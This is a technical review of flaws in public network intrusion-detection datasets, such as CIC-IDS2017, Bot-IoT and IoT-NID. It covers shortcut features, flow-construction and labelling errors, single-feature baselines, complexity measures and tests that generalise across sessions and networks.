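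Such uniform data can't show whether a complicated detector is worth the effort. LUCID, a well-known detector of flooding attacks, takes ten features from each of the first packets of a flow, or 100 values for ten packets, and passes them to a neural network. Flood replaced these values with three (total TCP size, total packet size and duration) and the neural network with a random forest. Both models had an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017, though LUCID may well be better on more varied traffic.

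The setting can also change between two datasets from the same institute. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a forest identified a flood tool called Hulk almost perfectly from the initial TCP window, which is how much data a machine offers to accept when a connection opens. In CIC-IDS2017, a forest using the same feature classified no Hulk flows correctly.

Some of the recorded attacks didn't work. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen report in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021) that the version of Hulk in CIC-IDS2017 mistakenly asks the web server to close its connections, when it is supposed to keep them open for about two minutes. In other datasets, researchers attacked ports where no program was listening. Flood found this in the ToN_IoT backdoor class, the Bot-IoT data theft class and the FTP brute-force class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Every attempt gets the same refusal, so a model only has to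 learn to recognize that refusal. Detecting failed attacks can be useful, but datasets should label them as failed.

Scripted benign users are just as uniform. In the DARPA data, all 214 SSH (secure remote login) connections had the same program version, while 666 real ones had 32 versions among them. Every benign mail connection opened with the customary greeting, and the only connections without it came from two attacks whose scripts skipped it. A detector could therefore catch both attacks by checking for a missing greeting, but about 3% of the real mail connections that Mahoney and Chan recorded also lacked one.

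The difference between the attack and benign scripts can matter more than either script alone. In CIC-IDS2017, the attackers targeted small web pages while the benign users visited large ones, which made total packet length a strong predictor of an attack.

### Connections cut in two

Features can be wrong even when the packets are correct, because a program has to assemble the packets into flows. For CIC-IDS2017, this program was CICFlowMeter, and Engelen and colleagues found a mistake in how it determined that a connection had ended.

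In TCP, a machine sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has nothing more to send. The other machine may still be sending, so the connection closes only after both have sent a FIN. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN. Suppose the hub in the thermostat example closes the connection after packet 5. The hub sends a FIN, the thermostat acknowledges it and sends its own FIN, and the hub acknowledges that. CICFlowMeter would record a flow of six packets, then start a second flow with the remaining packets. The second flow contains no data, but it gets the same label as the first.

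These leftovers made up 25.9% of all flows in the dataset. Their features varied with the attack tool, so a random forest learned to tell which attack a leftover came from, using values such as the header length and the initial window. For some attacks, it classified the leftovers more accurately than the flows that contained the attack.

The leftovers could also corrupt labels. When one timed out, the program sometimes swapped the source and destination of the next flow. The labelling rule checked for the attacker at only one end of a flow, so a swap could cause it to label an attack as benign.

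Engelen and colleagues fixed CICFlowMeter and rebuilt the dataset from the original captures. In a preliminary check, they also found flow-construction errors in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Goldschmidt and Chudá note that several newer datasets also use CICFlowMeter, so it is worth checking which version each one used.

### Labels assigned by rule

The labelling rule for CIC-IDS2017 used only the addresses and the time, so a connection could be labelled an attack even if the attacker never sent any data. Such connections were common. In the botnet recording, the controlling server rejected two out of three connections from the infected machines, and the forest had learned to recognise the rejections. Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows "attempted", except in the port scan, where an empty connection is part of the attack. In their experiments, they counted attempted attacks as benign.

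| Attack | Original flows | After repairing connections | After relabelling | F1, original | F1, repaired | F1, relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Slow HTTP test | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

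Overall, they rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the dataset, mostly by rejoining connections. Their table lists 447,362 attempted flows, but this looks like an error because the benign class shrank by exactly that number in the first step. The attack classes lost only 9,103 flows in the relabelling.

The forest's overall accuracy was 0.99 before, between and after the corrections, so it gave no sign of these problems.

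The repaired dataset may still contain shortcuts despite the higher F1 scores. The new rule moves a flow out of the attack class if the attacker sent no data, and the forest's features include how much data the attacker sent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from labels that now depend on a quantity the forest receives as input. The score for cross-site scripting is also based on only about seven test flows.

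ToN_IoT labels traffic by address, so ordinary DNS queries that the attacker's computer makes in the background are labelled as part of whatever attack is running. Flood found that DNS queries make up 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class and 28% in the cross-site scripting class. A model could correctly label more than half of those denial-of-service flows by learning to recognise the attacker's DNS queries.

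When several attack classes contain the same background traffic, the test data for a supposedly new attack includes traffic the model was trained on. Singla and colleagues trained a model on eight attack types from UNSW-NB15 and adapted it to a ninth using only 100 examples. Flood reproduced the experiment, and the adapted model outperformed an ordinary neural network by about six percentage points. After Flood removed flows that appeared in several classes, along with some suspicious features, the advantage fell to 1.5 points. With longer training, the ordinary network scored higher, at 84.4% against 83.5%.

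Wrong labels can also hide what a detector is able to do. CADE, by Yang and colleagues, is meant to recognise attacks unlike those in its training data. Its published test on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 included timestamps. Flood and Engelen repeated the test with and without timestamps, on both the original data and a corrected version.

| Unseen attack | F1, original data, with timestamp | F1, original data, without | F1, corrected data, without |
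|---|---|---|---|
| SSH brute force | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| Hulk | 1.000 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Infiltration | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.996 |

Flood writes that performance is severely degraded in every set-up except the original one, but this is true only of SSH brute force. On the other two attacks, CADE did badly only when it had neither the timestamp nor the corrected data. Its near-perfect scores on the corrected data might depend on some other shortcut, but its failure on infiltration in the original data can't be due to CADE alone.

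### Copies without a history

Datasets can pick up further errors after publication. For example, organisers of a data-mining contest turned an earlier version of the DARPA recordings into a table called KDD Cup 1999, and no paper explains exactly what they changed. Other researchers later produced NSL-KDD by removing the table's many repeated records and favouring examples that were hard to classify. This made the benchmark more difficult, but it couldn't fix the flaws in the original simulation.

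Duplicates can also appear when a dataset's makers process their files. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, copies of several benign flows ended up in the infiltration class. Each of these flows therefore has two labels, so any model will misclassify at least one copy.

Copying is now much easier because anyone can share machine-learning data on websites such as Kaggle. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a position paper, reviews a few intrusion datasets on Kaggle and reports severe problems with establishing where the data came from. It describes intrusion detection research as almost entirely incomparable and irreproducible. That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from a few datasets, but the concern about origins is well founded. Engelen and colleagues could find the leftover flows only because they had the packet captures and the source code of CICFlowMeter. Someone who downloads only a table of features can't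 tell a leftover flow from a short connection.

Goldschmidt and Chudá downloaded and analysed the 89 datasets in their survey. They found wrong timestamps, unexplained gaps in recordings, repeated entries and columns with the same value in every row, and the documentation often didn't mention these faults. Dataset makers who publish their packets rarely include the code and settings they used for feature extraction and labelling. Goldschmidt and Chudá accept that every dataset will age and that no testbed can cover every attack, but they consider poor documentation and processing errors entirely avoidable.

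Researchers who use the data could catch some of these errors. In *Recurrent Biases and Fallacies in Dataset-Driven Intrusion Detection Research*, Muhammad (2026) found recurring confirmation bias and sampling bias in how studies from 2020 to 2024 justified their choice of dataset. Flood and Engelen reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used the seven datasets. They found evidence in only three that anyone had looked at the packets, and no sign in any of the 38 that anyone knew some of the attacks had failed.

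## Measuring how much one feature can do

Examining a packet capture takes time and skill. An easier check is to train a very simple model and compare its score with those of complicated ones. If the simple model does nearly as well, the dataset is easy, and someone should find out why.

### Holte's one-rule classifier

This check is older than most intrusion datasets. Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested a program called 1R, which classifies every example by one feature. It works in three steps:

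1. For each feature, 1R counts how many examples of each class have each value. It first divides a numerical feature into intervals. Each interval except the last must contain more than six examples of one class, so that the program can't memorise single examples. (Holte used a lower limit for the two smallest datasets.)
2. It labels each value or interval with its most common class.
3. It keeps the feature whose rule makes the fewest errors on the training data.

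In the invented UDP flood recording from the section on packet size, every flood packet has 542 bytes, while some benign packets are smaller and others are larger. 1R would divide packet size into three intervals, label the middle one "attack" and make no errors.

Holte compared 1R with C4, a standard decision-tree program, on 16 datasets, none of them about network traffic. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average, but the difference fell to 3.1 points when two datasets with large gaps were excluded. In predicting US Congress members' party from their votes, 1R scored 95.2% and C4 scored 95.6%. In judging chess positions, 1R scored 67.6% and C4 scored 99.2%.

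Holte suggested using the accuracy of the best single-feature rule as a benchmark for new methods. The usual benchmark was the share of the largest class, which is often very easy to beat. He also warned about features that identify individual examples, such as a patient's name. A rule based on names is perfect on the training data but fails on new patients, so testing on an independent set reveals the problem. A random split by packet wouldn't reveal the same problem with source ports, because packets from one connection can end up in both the training and test sets.

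### Fourteen traffic datasets, one comparison per feature

In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues applied an even simpler model to 17 security datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malware. The traffic comes mostly from office or enterprise networks, not from IoT devices. They had already removed the addresses, ports and times that their 2022 study identified as shortcuts. They had also removed other suspicious features from NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15 and a pooled collection of datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity (CIC).

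Each feature was allowed one threshold, which makes a decision tree with a single cut, and the result was measured by the area under the ROC curve. For a detector that gives each flow a score, this curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible alarm threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen attack flow scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. The area is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

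A single comparison sorts the flows into only two groups, so the curve has one point between its two ends, and the area is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{2}.$$

In the invented flood recording, the best single cut is at 371 bytes. It flags every flood packet but also 120 of the 400 benign packets, for an area of $(1 + 1 - 0.3)/2 = 0.85$. Holte's 1R would get an area of 1 from the same feature because it can use several intervals. A model with one comparison is therefore a very weak baseline, and a feature may separate attacks from benign traffic much better than its score from that model suggests.

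The highest result came from USB-IDS-1, a 2021 dataset with four denial-of-service attacks recorded while different defences were running. The initial TCP window had an area under the ROC curve of 0.999, which means its true-positive rate was 0.998 higher than its false-positive rate. D'hooge and colleagues had expected the different defences to make the traffic more varied, but 46 of the 77 features had some separating power. They used the dataset's own training and test split, so a random split can't explain the result.

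The window may well be a shortcut here. It detected the Hulk flood tool in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but failed completely on Hulk in CIC-IDS2017. D'hooge and colleagues removed only the identifying features from USB-IDS-1, so nobody had vetted the window before the test.

### What a score of 0.5 means

On CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, which had only 9 and 12 features left after the removals, no single comparison did better than chance. The source port, one of the removed features, did far better in an earlier thesis by Serentellos. According to *Measuring the quality of publicly available synthetic IDS datasets* (Brussen, 2021), it classified CTU-13 almost perfectly on its own, because Windows and Linux machines choose their ports differently.

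D'hooge and colleagues conclude that no method could do well on the remaining features of these two datasets. A test with one comparison per feature supports that conclusion only weakly, because it doesn't cover combinations of features and the class sizes may have hidden some of the evidence.

CIDDS-001 has 11,875 attack flows and 4,354,282 benign ones, or one attack in 368 flows. If 90% of the attacks and 1% of the benign flows lay above some threshold, that would be about 10,700 attacks and 43,500 benign flows, so about four-fifths of the flows above the threshold would be benign. A tree that splits there and outputs only the more common label on each side calls every flow benign and gets an area under the ROC curve of 0.5. If it outputs the share of attacks on each side instead, the area is 0.945. D'hooge and colleagues write that a feature has no predictive power when benign flows are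 the majority at every value, which suggests that their models output labels rather than shares.

### An average of one-rule models

A single comparison ignores all other features, so D'hooge and colleagues also built an ensemble that averages, with equal weight, the outputs of every one-comparison model that does better than chance. If 30 of 40 models flag a flow, its score is 0.75. They set the alarm threshold at the score that gave the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates on the training data.

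Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. On NSL-KDD, the best single-feature model had an area of 0.819, and the ensemble of 22 models had 0.929. Averaging can also hurt, since many weak models can outweigh a few good ones. On UNSW-NB15, the best single-feature model had an area of 0.781, and the ensemble had 0.776. D'hooge and colleagues point out that weighting each model by its performance would reduce this problem.

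Neither dataset's official test set is a random sample of the training data, which may be one reason the scores are lower than on many newer datasets. The removals also lowered the top scores on UNSW-NB15, where the best two features had both used the TTL and had areas above 0.85.

### Why pooling made the task harder

D'hooge and colleagues tested some of the same attack types in two versions of the CIC data: the repaired CIC-IDS2017 from Engelen and colleagues, and the pooled collection of more than nine million flows from four datasets.

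| Attack | Best feature, repaired CIC-IDS2017 | Best feature, pooled data | Ensemble, repaired CIC-IDS2017 | Ensemble, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service | 0.998 | 0.728 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| Denial of service | 0.899 | 0.817 | 0.965 | 0.905 |
| Brute force | 0.975 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Port scan | 0.955 | 0.865 | 0.993 | 0.926 |
| Botnet | 0.950 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
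| Web attack | 0.894 | 0.804 | 0.969 | 0.886 |

All figures are areas under the ROC curve. The pooled scores are all lower, and the largest drop is for distributed denial of service, where many machines attack one target.

Suppose benign flows have a mean packet size between 200 and 600 bytes. Flood packets are 900 bytes in one dataset and 100 bytes in another, so a single cut separates the classes perfectly in either dataset. If someone merges the two, with equal numbers of flows from each, a cut at 750 bytes detects only the first flood and a cut at 150 bytes detects only the second. Either cut has a true-positive rate of 0.5 with no false alarms, so the area under its ROC curve is 0.75, down from 1 in the separate datasets.

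The comparison in the table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the pooled version also has fewer features (58 instead of 77). But the missing features can't fully explain the drop for distributed denial of service. On the repaired dataset, the mean size of the packets that the victim sent back had an area of at least 0.993 for this attack. That feature was still in the pooled data, where it ranked in the top five for botnets and port scans. It was no longer in the top five for distributed denial of service, so its area there was at most 0.702.

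D'hooge and colleagues take this as a reason to make datasets compatible, so that researchers can combine them. The added variety makes the benchmark harder for a one-comparison model, but in the toy example a tree with two cuts still classifies the merged data perfectly, because it can learn the packet size of each flood. If researchers pool a few recordings, a model may only need to memorise a few more settings.

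### Single features and small sets in IoT data

For IoT traffic, the closest equivalent is Flood's one-feature test, in which a random forest identified every attack class in Bot-IoT almost perfectly. The forest can split its one feature at many thresholds, so it is a better measure of what the feature can do than a single comparison.

Other studies of IoT data have reduced the number of features, but not to one. *An accurate IoT Intrusion Detection Framework using Apache Spark* (2022) used five features in its last round of tests on Bot-IoT. The random forest made about 50% more mistakes than before, but its average F-measure over all the tests was still above 99.2%. With the same five features, naive Bayes, a probabilistic method that treats the features as independent, labelled all but four packets as attacks. Data that are easy for threshold rules may therefore be difficult for another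 simple model, so the failure of one baseline isn't enough to show that a benchmark is hard.

*Efficient Network Traffic Feature Sets for IoT Intrusion Detection* (2024) reports scores of about 99.99% for three tree-based models on IoT-23. Two features accounted for more than 55% of the total importance. Both count the bytes that the client sent, one with packet headers and one without, so they contain nearly the same information. However, importance measures how much a model relies on a feature when it also has the others, so a feature with a 30% share could perform very well or very badly alone.

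ToN_IoT seems harder. *Feature Analysis for Machine Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection* (2021) found that the best six features did much worse on it than the complete set, whereas three features were enough for an area of 0.965 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. This seems to conflict with Flood, who, for most ToN_IoT attack classes, found a single feature that nearly identified the class. The difference may be that Flood tested each attack separately. If a different feature identifies each attack, a model that has to detect all of them needs many features, even though each attack is easy to detect on its own.

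*Understanding Statistical and Temporal Representations for Large-Scale IoT DDoS Detection* (Wicaksono, Setiadi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary traffic statistics with a neural network that reads sequences of traffic, using *CICIoT2023*. The statistics alone gave 99.36% accuracy, and adding the network improved on this only marginally. The paper didn't test single features, but its results also leave little room for a complex model to show an advantage.

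### Packet rate against 115 features

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022) tested a baseline that, unlike all those so far, doesn't learn from labelled attacks. It used the *Kitsune* recording of a Mirai infection, where the packet rate jumps when the attack begins.

Their only feature was the number of packets in a sliding window of ten seconds. They counted packets over a stretch of clean traffic and found the quartiles, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, which cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the counts. The distance between them is the interquartile range, $IQR = Q_3 - Q_1$. The thresholds are

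$$\tau_{\text{low}} = Q_1 - 1.5 \cdot IQR, \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = Q_3 + 1.5 \cdot IQR.$$

The detector treats packets as benign while the count stays between two thresholds and as malicious otherwise. The thresholds are set by the standard rule for marking outliers in a box plot. For example, with quartiles of 200 and 320 packets, the interquartile range is 120 and the thresholds are 20 and 500.

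Arp and colleagues compared it with *Kitsune*, which passes 115 features to 12 small neural networks. A final network uses the errors these networks make in reproducing their inputs to score how unusual the packet is.

| Detector | Area under the ROC curve | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.001 | Recall at a false-positive rate of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kitsune* | 0.968 | 0.882 | 0.873 |
| Packet count, box-plot rule | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

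The packet-count rule does better than *Kitsune* in every column. At one false alarm per thousand benign packets, *Kitsune* misses nearly 12% of the attack packets, while the rule misses 0.4%. The rule's three scores are consistent, since a detector with a recall of 0.996 and no false alarms has an area under the ROC curve of $(1 + 0.996 - 0)/2 = 0.998$.

This was so easy because the packet rate jumped so much. If attacks make up about 84% of the recording's packets, as the earlier packet-size scores suggest, and nearly all of them arrived after minute 74, the average rate rose from about 28 packets a second to about 240. By contrast, Arp and colleagues expect a real infection to account for only a tiny proportion of a network's traffic.

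A window feature can therefore be a shortcut too. Kostas and colleagues recommend window features over individual packet features because they capture how packets relate to each other. A packet count does capture this, but the thresholds here are specific to one quiet network. Adding one surveillance camera like those in *Kitsune*'s other recordings would raise the packet rate about as much as the infection did, and the rule would flag all later traffic.

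Training without attack labels doesn't prevent this either. The box-plot rule had no attack data before the test, so it couldn't have learned the attacker's settings or the laboratory's schedule. It only needed the attack to differ conspicuously from the clean traffic. An anomaly detector can therefore benefit from an unrealistic difference just as a classifier can.

Arp and colleagues argue that this recording alone can't justify the extra computation *Kitsune* needs. *Kitsune* is meant to run on small devices with little computing power, and counting packets would use far less of it. They don't claim that the packet count would find Mirai on a real network, or that *Kitsune* can't detect other attacks.

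### Data complexity scores

A baseline measures how well one model does. Another approach is to measure, before choosing a model, how hard the two classes are to separate. *How Complex is your classification problem* (Lorena, Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes 22 such measures in six families.

| Family | Number of measures | What they look at |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 5 | how much the classes overlap on the features |
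| Linearity | 3 | how well a straight boundary separates the classes |
| Neighbourhood | 6 | whether similar examples have the same label |
| Network | 3 | how densely a graph connects similar examples of the same class |
| Dimensionality | 3 | how many features, or combinations of features, the data need |
| Class imbalance | 2 | how unequal the classes are in size |

One measure, called maximum individual feature efficiency, is the share of all examples that lie strictly inside the range where the two classes' values for a feature overlap. This range runs from the larger of the classes' minimums to the smaller of their maximums. With several features, the measure is the lowest share for any one feature.

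The invented flood recording can serve as an example with a small change. There are 400 benign packets with sizes from 60 to 1,514 bytes. Of the 600 flood packets, 100 now have 540 bytes, 400 have 542 and 100 have 544. The larger minimum is 540 and the smaller maximum is 544, so the shared range is 540 to 544 bytes. The 400 packets of 542 bytes lie inside it, which gives

$$\frac{400}{1000} = 0.4.$$

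This describes the data poorly, because no benign packet is close in size to the flood packets and two cuts still separate the classes perfectly. The measure treats every value between a class's minimum and maximum as belonging to that class, even if there is a wide gap between them. If all the flood packets had exactly 542 bytes, the shared range would have no width and the result would be 0. A variation of four bytes raises the measure from 0 to 0.4 without making the attack any harder to detect.

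Other measures give very different answers for the same 1,000 packets.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's discriminant ratio, inverted | compares the distance between the class averages with the spread inside each class | 0.993 |
| Individual feature efficiency | share of packets inside the shared range | 0.400 |
| Borderline points | share of packets with a link to the other class, when the shortest possible links join all packets | 0.004 |
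| Volume of overlap | width of the shared range divided by the full range, 4/1,454 | 0.003 |
| Nearest-neighbour error | share of packets whose most similar other packet has a different label | 0.000 |

Higher values are meant to indicate a harder problem. Fisher's ratio makes the recording look almost impossible to classify because the average packet sizes are close, at 478 bytes for benign traffic and 542 for the flood. The nearest-neighbour error correctly shows that classifying it is trivial. Lorena and colleagues warn that each measure has limitations like these and that a unified interpretation isn't easy, and they recommend looking at several measures together.

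The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The neighbourhood and network measures require the distance between every pair of examples, and the Mirai recording has about 290 billion pairs of packets. Fitting a one-comparison model only requires sorting the packets by size.

### Packet size and the level of 45

Kostas and colleagues averaged all 22 measures into one data complexity score from 0 to 100. They calculated it separately for packet size and for time on the three recordings from their single-feature tests. The scores fit the results of those tests, with a low complexity for size on the UDP flood and for time on Mirai and video injection. (One sentence in the preprint gives the last two a low size complexity and a high time complexity, which conflicts with the results table and with the discussion that follows it.)

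They then tried to separate every attack type in IoT-NID from benign traffic using packet size alone. The decision tree tended to do better when the complexity score was lower. Below a score of about 45, which they call the critical level, packet size alone separated the attacks very successfully.

That relationship is partly built into the score. Two of the 22 measures are the error rates of a nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear classifier. When simple models make few errors on a set of packets, a decision tree will usually do well on them too.

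The number 45 is also hard to apply to other data because it comes from one feature, one learning algorithm and the attacks in one dataset. Some of the 22 measures don't depend on how well the feature separates the classes. One dimensionality measure gives the share of the original dimensions needed to describe most of the variation in the data. With a single feature this is always 1, which adds about 4.5 points to every score. One imbalance measure depends only on class sizes. It is 0 for equal classes and about 0.91 for the very unequal ones in the video injection recording, so it adds about four points there. Comparing two features on one recording is therefore safer than comparing scores between recordings.

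A low score also doesn't indicate whether a rule will work on other data. Lorena and colleagues say the measures give only an apparent complexity, because they depend on the particular examples collected. The floods in sessions 2 and 3 of IoT-NID are both easy to separate by packet size, yet a decision tree trained on one failed completely on the other. Scoring each session separately would not have predicted that failure.

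### What a strong baseline proves

When one feature scores nearly as well as the best published detectors, the benchmark can't rank complex models. Suppose a one-rule classifier makes 10 errors on 10,000 test flows, one neural network makes six and another makes four. Each error count would vary by two or three from one random test set to the next, so the order of the two networks could easily change. D'hooge and colleagues found that the gains from new detectors in the research they reviewed were indistinguishable from the variation between runs.

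A larger test set reduces random variation but doesn't remove labelling errors. With a million flows, a difference of 0.02 percentage points in accuracy would be 200 flows, and a model could have that many more counted as correct by reproducing labelling mistakes like those in the original CIC-IDS2017.

D'hooge and colleagues want researchers to compare every new detector with well-tuned boosted trees and to know how well a one-rule classifier does on the same data. Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in malware detection. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It*, they tested simple models on eleven malware datasets and found that a few features dominated the classification, with a gap of only 5.6 percentage points between simple and complex models.

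A strong baseline doesn't prove that the feature is spurious. Holte judged that most of the 16 datasets represented real problems, and simple rules did well on many of them. A single vote can reveal a politician's party because parties vote together. When Holte deleted the most informative vote, 1R still scored 86.8%. In network traffic, a count of half-open connections might detect a SYN flood almost perfectly, because the attack works by leaving connections half-open.

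The brute-force result in the pooled CIC data could be real evidence of an attack or a shortcut. The best single feature had an area under the curve of 0.964, and the top five were mainly counts of the data sent in each direction. Password guessing consists of many short, similar exchanges, so these counts may be real evidence. They may also reflect the tool the testbed used and the lack of ordinary logins alongside the attack traffic. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another, so researchers need to define beforehand what the detector should recognise.

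A low single-feature score doesn't rule out a shortcut either. In the invented 120-minute recording, a tree with six time thresholds classifies every flow correctly. The best single threshold, at minute 30, catches every attack but flags two-thirds of the benign flows, so the area under the ROC curve is only 0.67. Anyone who tested time with one threshold would probably have kept it as a feature.

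Features can also become informative in combination. Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) extended Holte's method to address this in *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*. They found that most practical learning programs often dismissed a feature as irrelevant when it was highly relevant in combination with others.

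## Tests on other sessions, later traffic and other networks

A one-rule baseline can show that a dataset is easy, but to test whether a rule works beyond that dataset, researchers need traffic from another time or place. Evaluations vary in how much they change between training and testing, from almost nothing in a random split to nearly everything in a dataset from another laboratory.

| Test data | Shortcuts the test can expose | Shortcuts it can leave hidden |
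|---|---|---|
| Random examples from the training recordings | Almost none | Nearly all those described so far |
| A separate session of the same attack | Source ports, sequence numbers, tool settings that changed between sessions | Settings that stayed the same, fixed addresses, the testbed's operating systems |
| Later traffic from the same network | Dates and times, if the later period has both attacks and benign traffic | Anything permanent about the network, such as the attacker's address |
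| A dataset from another network | Addresses, schedules, typical traffic volumes | Attack tools, software and testbed habits that both laboratories share |

Whether a shortcut works on another session depends partly on luck. Packet size passed a test on one separate session of the IoT-NID flood but failed on another, because only the second session used a different packet size from the training data. Low scores also need careful interpretation, since the harder tests change several things at once.

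### Whole attacks held out

*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) compared several of these tests on office and enterprise datasets. With a random 70/30 split, a random forest had an F1 of 0.997 on CIC-IDS2017. When Campos tested on one attack campaign at a time and trained on no flows from that campaign, the best F1 was 0.596. A model that also had to name the attack type correctly labelled none of the infiltration flows and 0.5% of the password-guessing flows.

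Leakage explains only part of this drop. Each of the dataset's five denial-of-service tools counted as a campaign, so the model often had to recognise a tool it had never seen. Campos also discarded some benign training data and limited the depth of the trees, but did neither for the random split. Much of the loss probably came from the labelling and flow-construction errors described earlier, since the same procedure gave an F1 of 0.949 on a corrected version of the same recordings. However, that version leaves out failed attacks, which may make the task easier.

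On UNSW-NB15, the random forest kept a balanced accuracy (the average of the recalls for attacks and benign traffic) of 99.3% with campaigns held out. This score may depend on the TTL, which nearly separates the two classes in that dataset. Campos lists a feature derived from the TTL among those removed, but not the TTL itself. If the TTL stayed in, holding out campaigns couldn't expose the model's reliance on it, because it separates the classes in all of them.

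In *Integrity-Aware Evaluation of IoT Intrusion Detection*, Fadhil (2026) held out whole services and whole attack types from RT-IoT2022, an IoT testbed dataset. The paper warrants some caution because the journal accepted it on the day it arrived, and because Fadhil writes that the detector missed all the DNS attacks while the results table gives a recall of 0.784. The table is probably right, since calculating macro-F1 from its recall and false-positive rate gives the value printed beside them.

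In cross-validation, without ports or service names, the random forest had a macro-F1 of 0.996. The holdout results were much less even.

| Held out of training | Attacks detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP traffic | 98.5% | 0.1% |
| DNS traffic | 78.4% | 0.7% |
| SSL (encrypted) traffic | 100% | 28.4% |
| UDP scan with Nmap | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| ARP spoofing | 46.8% | 0.1% |
| Five other attack types, one at a time | 99.8–100% | 0.8–0.9% |

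A model trained without SSL connections flagged more than a quarter of the benign ones as attacks. The near-perfect results in the last row are less impressive than they look, because three of those five attacks are scans with Nmap, a free scanning program. When each was held out, the model still trained on the other Nmap scans. The UDP scan also uses Nmap, but the training data contained no similar scan, and the model missed most of it.

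### How much later is later?

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a preprint, isolates the effect of the split better than Campos's comparison does. It keeps the models, features and data the same and changes only which flows from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, an enterprise dataset, go into the 60% used for training and the 40% used for testing. The models assigned each flow to one of 15 classes.

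| Split | Macro-F1 of three models |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.79–0.82 |
| Earliest 60% of each class for training, the rest for testing | 0.79–0.82 |
| One cut in time across the whole dataset | about 0.02 |

The preprint attributes the collapse to unseen attacks rather than gradual change in the traffic. That seems right, but part of the collapse was inevitable. Seven attack types occurred only after the cut, and a classifier can't output a label that was missing from its training data, so its recall on those seven had to be zero. It might still have recognised some of them as attacks of another kind. The random forest's false-positive rate of 0.1% doesn't show whether it did, because that rate is calculated only from benign flows.

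The good result in the middle row is also limited. Attacks in this dataset ran on different days, and some ran only once. For those, the "later" flows come from the same run of the same tool, perhaps an hour later, and would still have the same fixed packet size or default web page. The result therefore shows that the models performed well on the rest of an attack they had already been trained on, which is a weak test for shortcuts.

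A better test would use a new run of a known attack and benign traffic, both recorded weeks after the training data. Neither the date nor an unknown attack type could then determine the score. The preprint's two time-ordered splits don't provide such a test, and the dataset spans only ten days.

### IoTGeM: choosing features with another network's data

Kostas and colleagues designed *IoTGeM* to produce detectors that work on other networks. They trained a separate model for each of ten attacks in IoT-NID, one of only two datasets they found with real IoT devices and repeated sessions. The features come from the rolling and expanding windows described at the start of this reference. They chose the length of the rolling windows by trying lengths from two to 20 packets on two man-in-the-middle recordings from *Kitsune*, which they didn't use in the main experiments.

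They then reduced the features in three steps:

1. They deleted values that identify a device or session, such as checksums, packet IDs and port numbers.
2. They trained a tree on each remaining feature alone and tested it by cross-validation, on another session, and on separate validation data, usually from another dataset. A feature earned a vote wherever its kappa was above zero. It needed at least two votes, including the one from the separate data.
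3. They searched for a good combination of the surviving features with a genetic algorithm. This kind of program scores many combinations, recombines the best ones with some random changes, and repeats the process, here for 25 rounds.

Kostas and colleagues trained each candidate feature combination on IoT-NID and guided the search with scores from separate validation data. Most researchers would compute those scores on the training dataset, where a combination that relies on one laboratory's settings does well. Such a combination should do badly on the separate data and drop out of the search. Kostas and colleagues kept further data for the final test because the search had already used the validation data.

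The second step's threshold, a kappa barely above zero, is low. Because the step tests each feature alone, it can also miss useful combinations of features.

The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores. The first three columns show the best score from eight learning algorithms, and the best algorithm may vary. The last column shows only XGBoost, a boosted-tree model.

| Attack | Cross-validation | Another session | Final test data | Final test data, XGBoost only |
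|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN flood | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| HTTP flood | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ACK flood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Port scan | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.945 |
| Host discovery by Mirai | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.811 |
| Host discovery by a scanning tool | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| UDP flood | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.941 | 0.218 |
| Password guessing | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.738 | 0.313 |
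| Operating-system detection | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.691 | 0.551 |
| ARP spoofing | 0.997 | 0.733 | 0.567 | 0.349 |

Kostas and colleagues summarise this as 99% for five attacks and 94% for UDP floods. The scores for SYN and HTTP floods support this claim, since random forests and boosted trees both reach 1.000.

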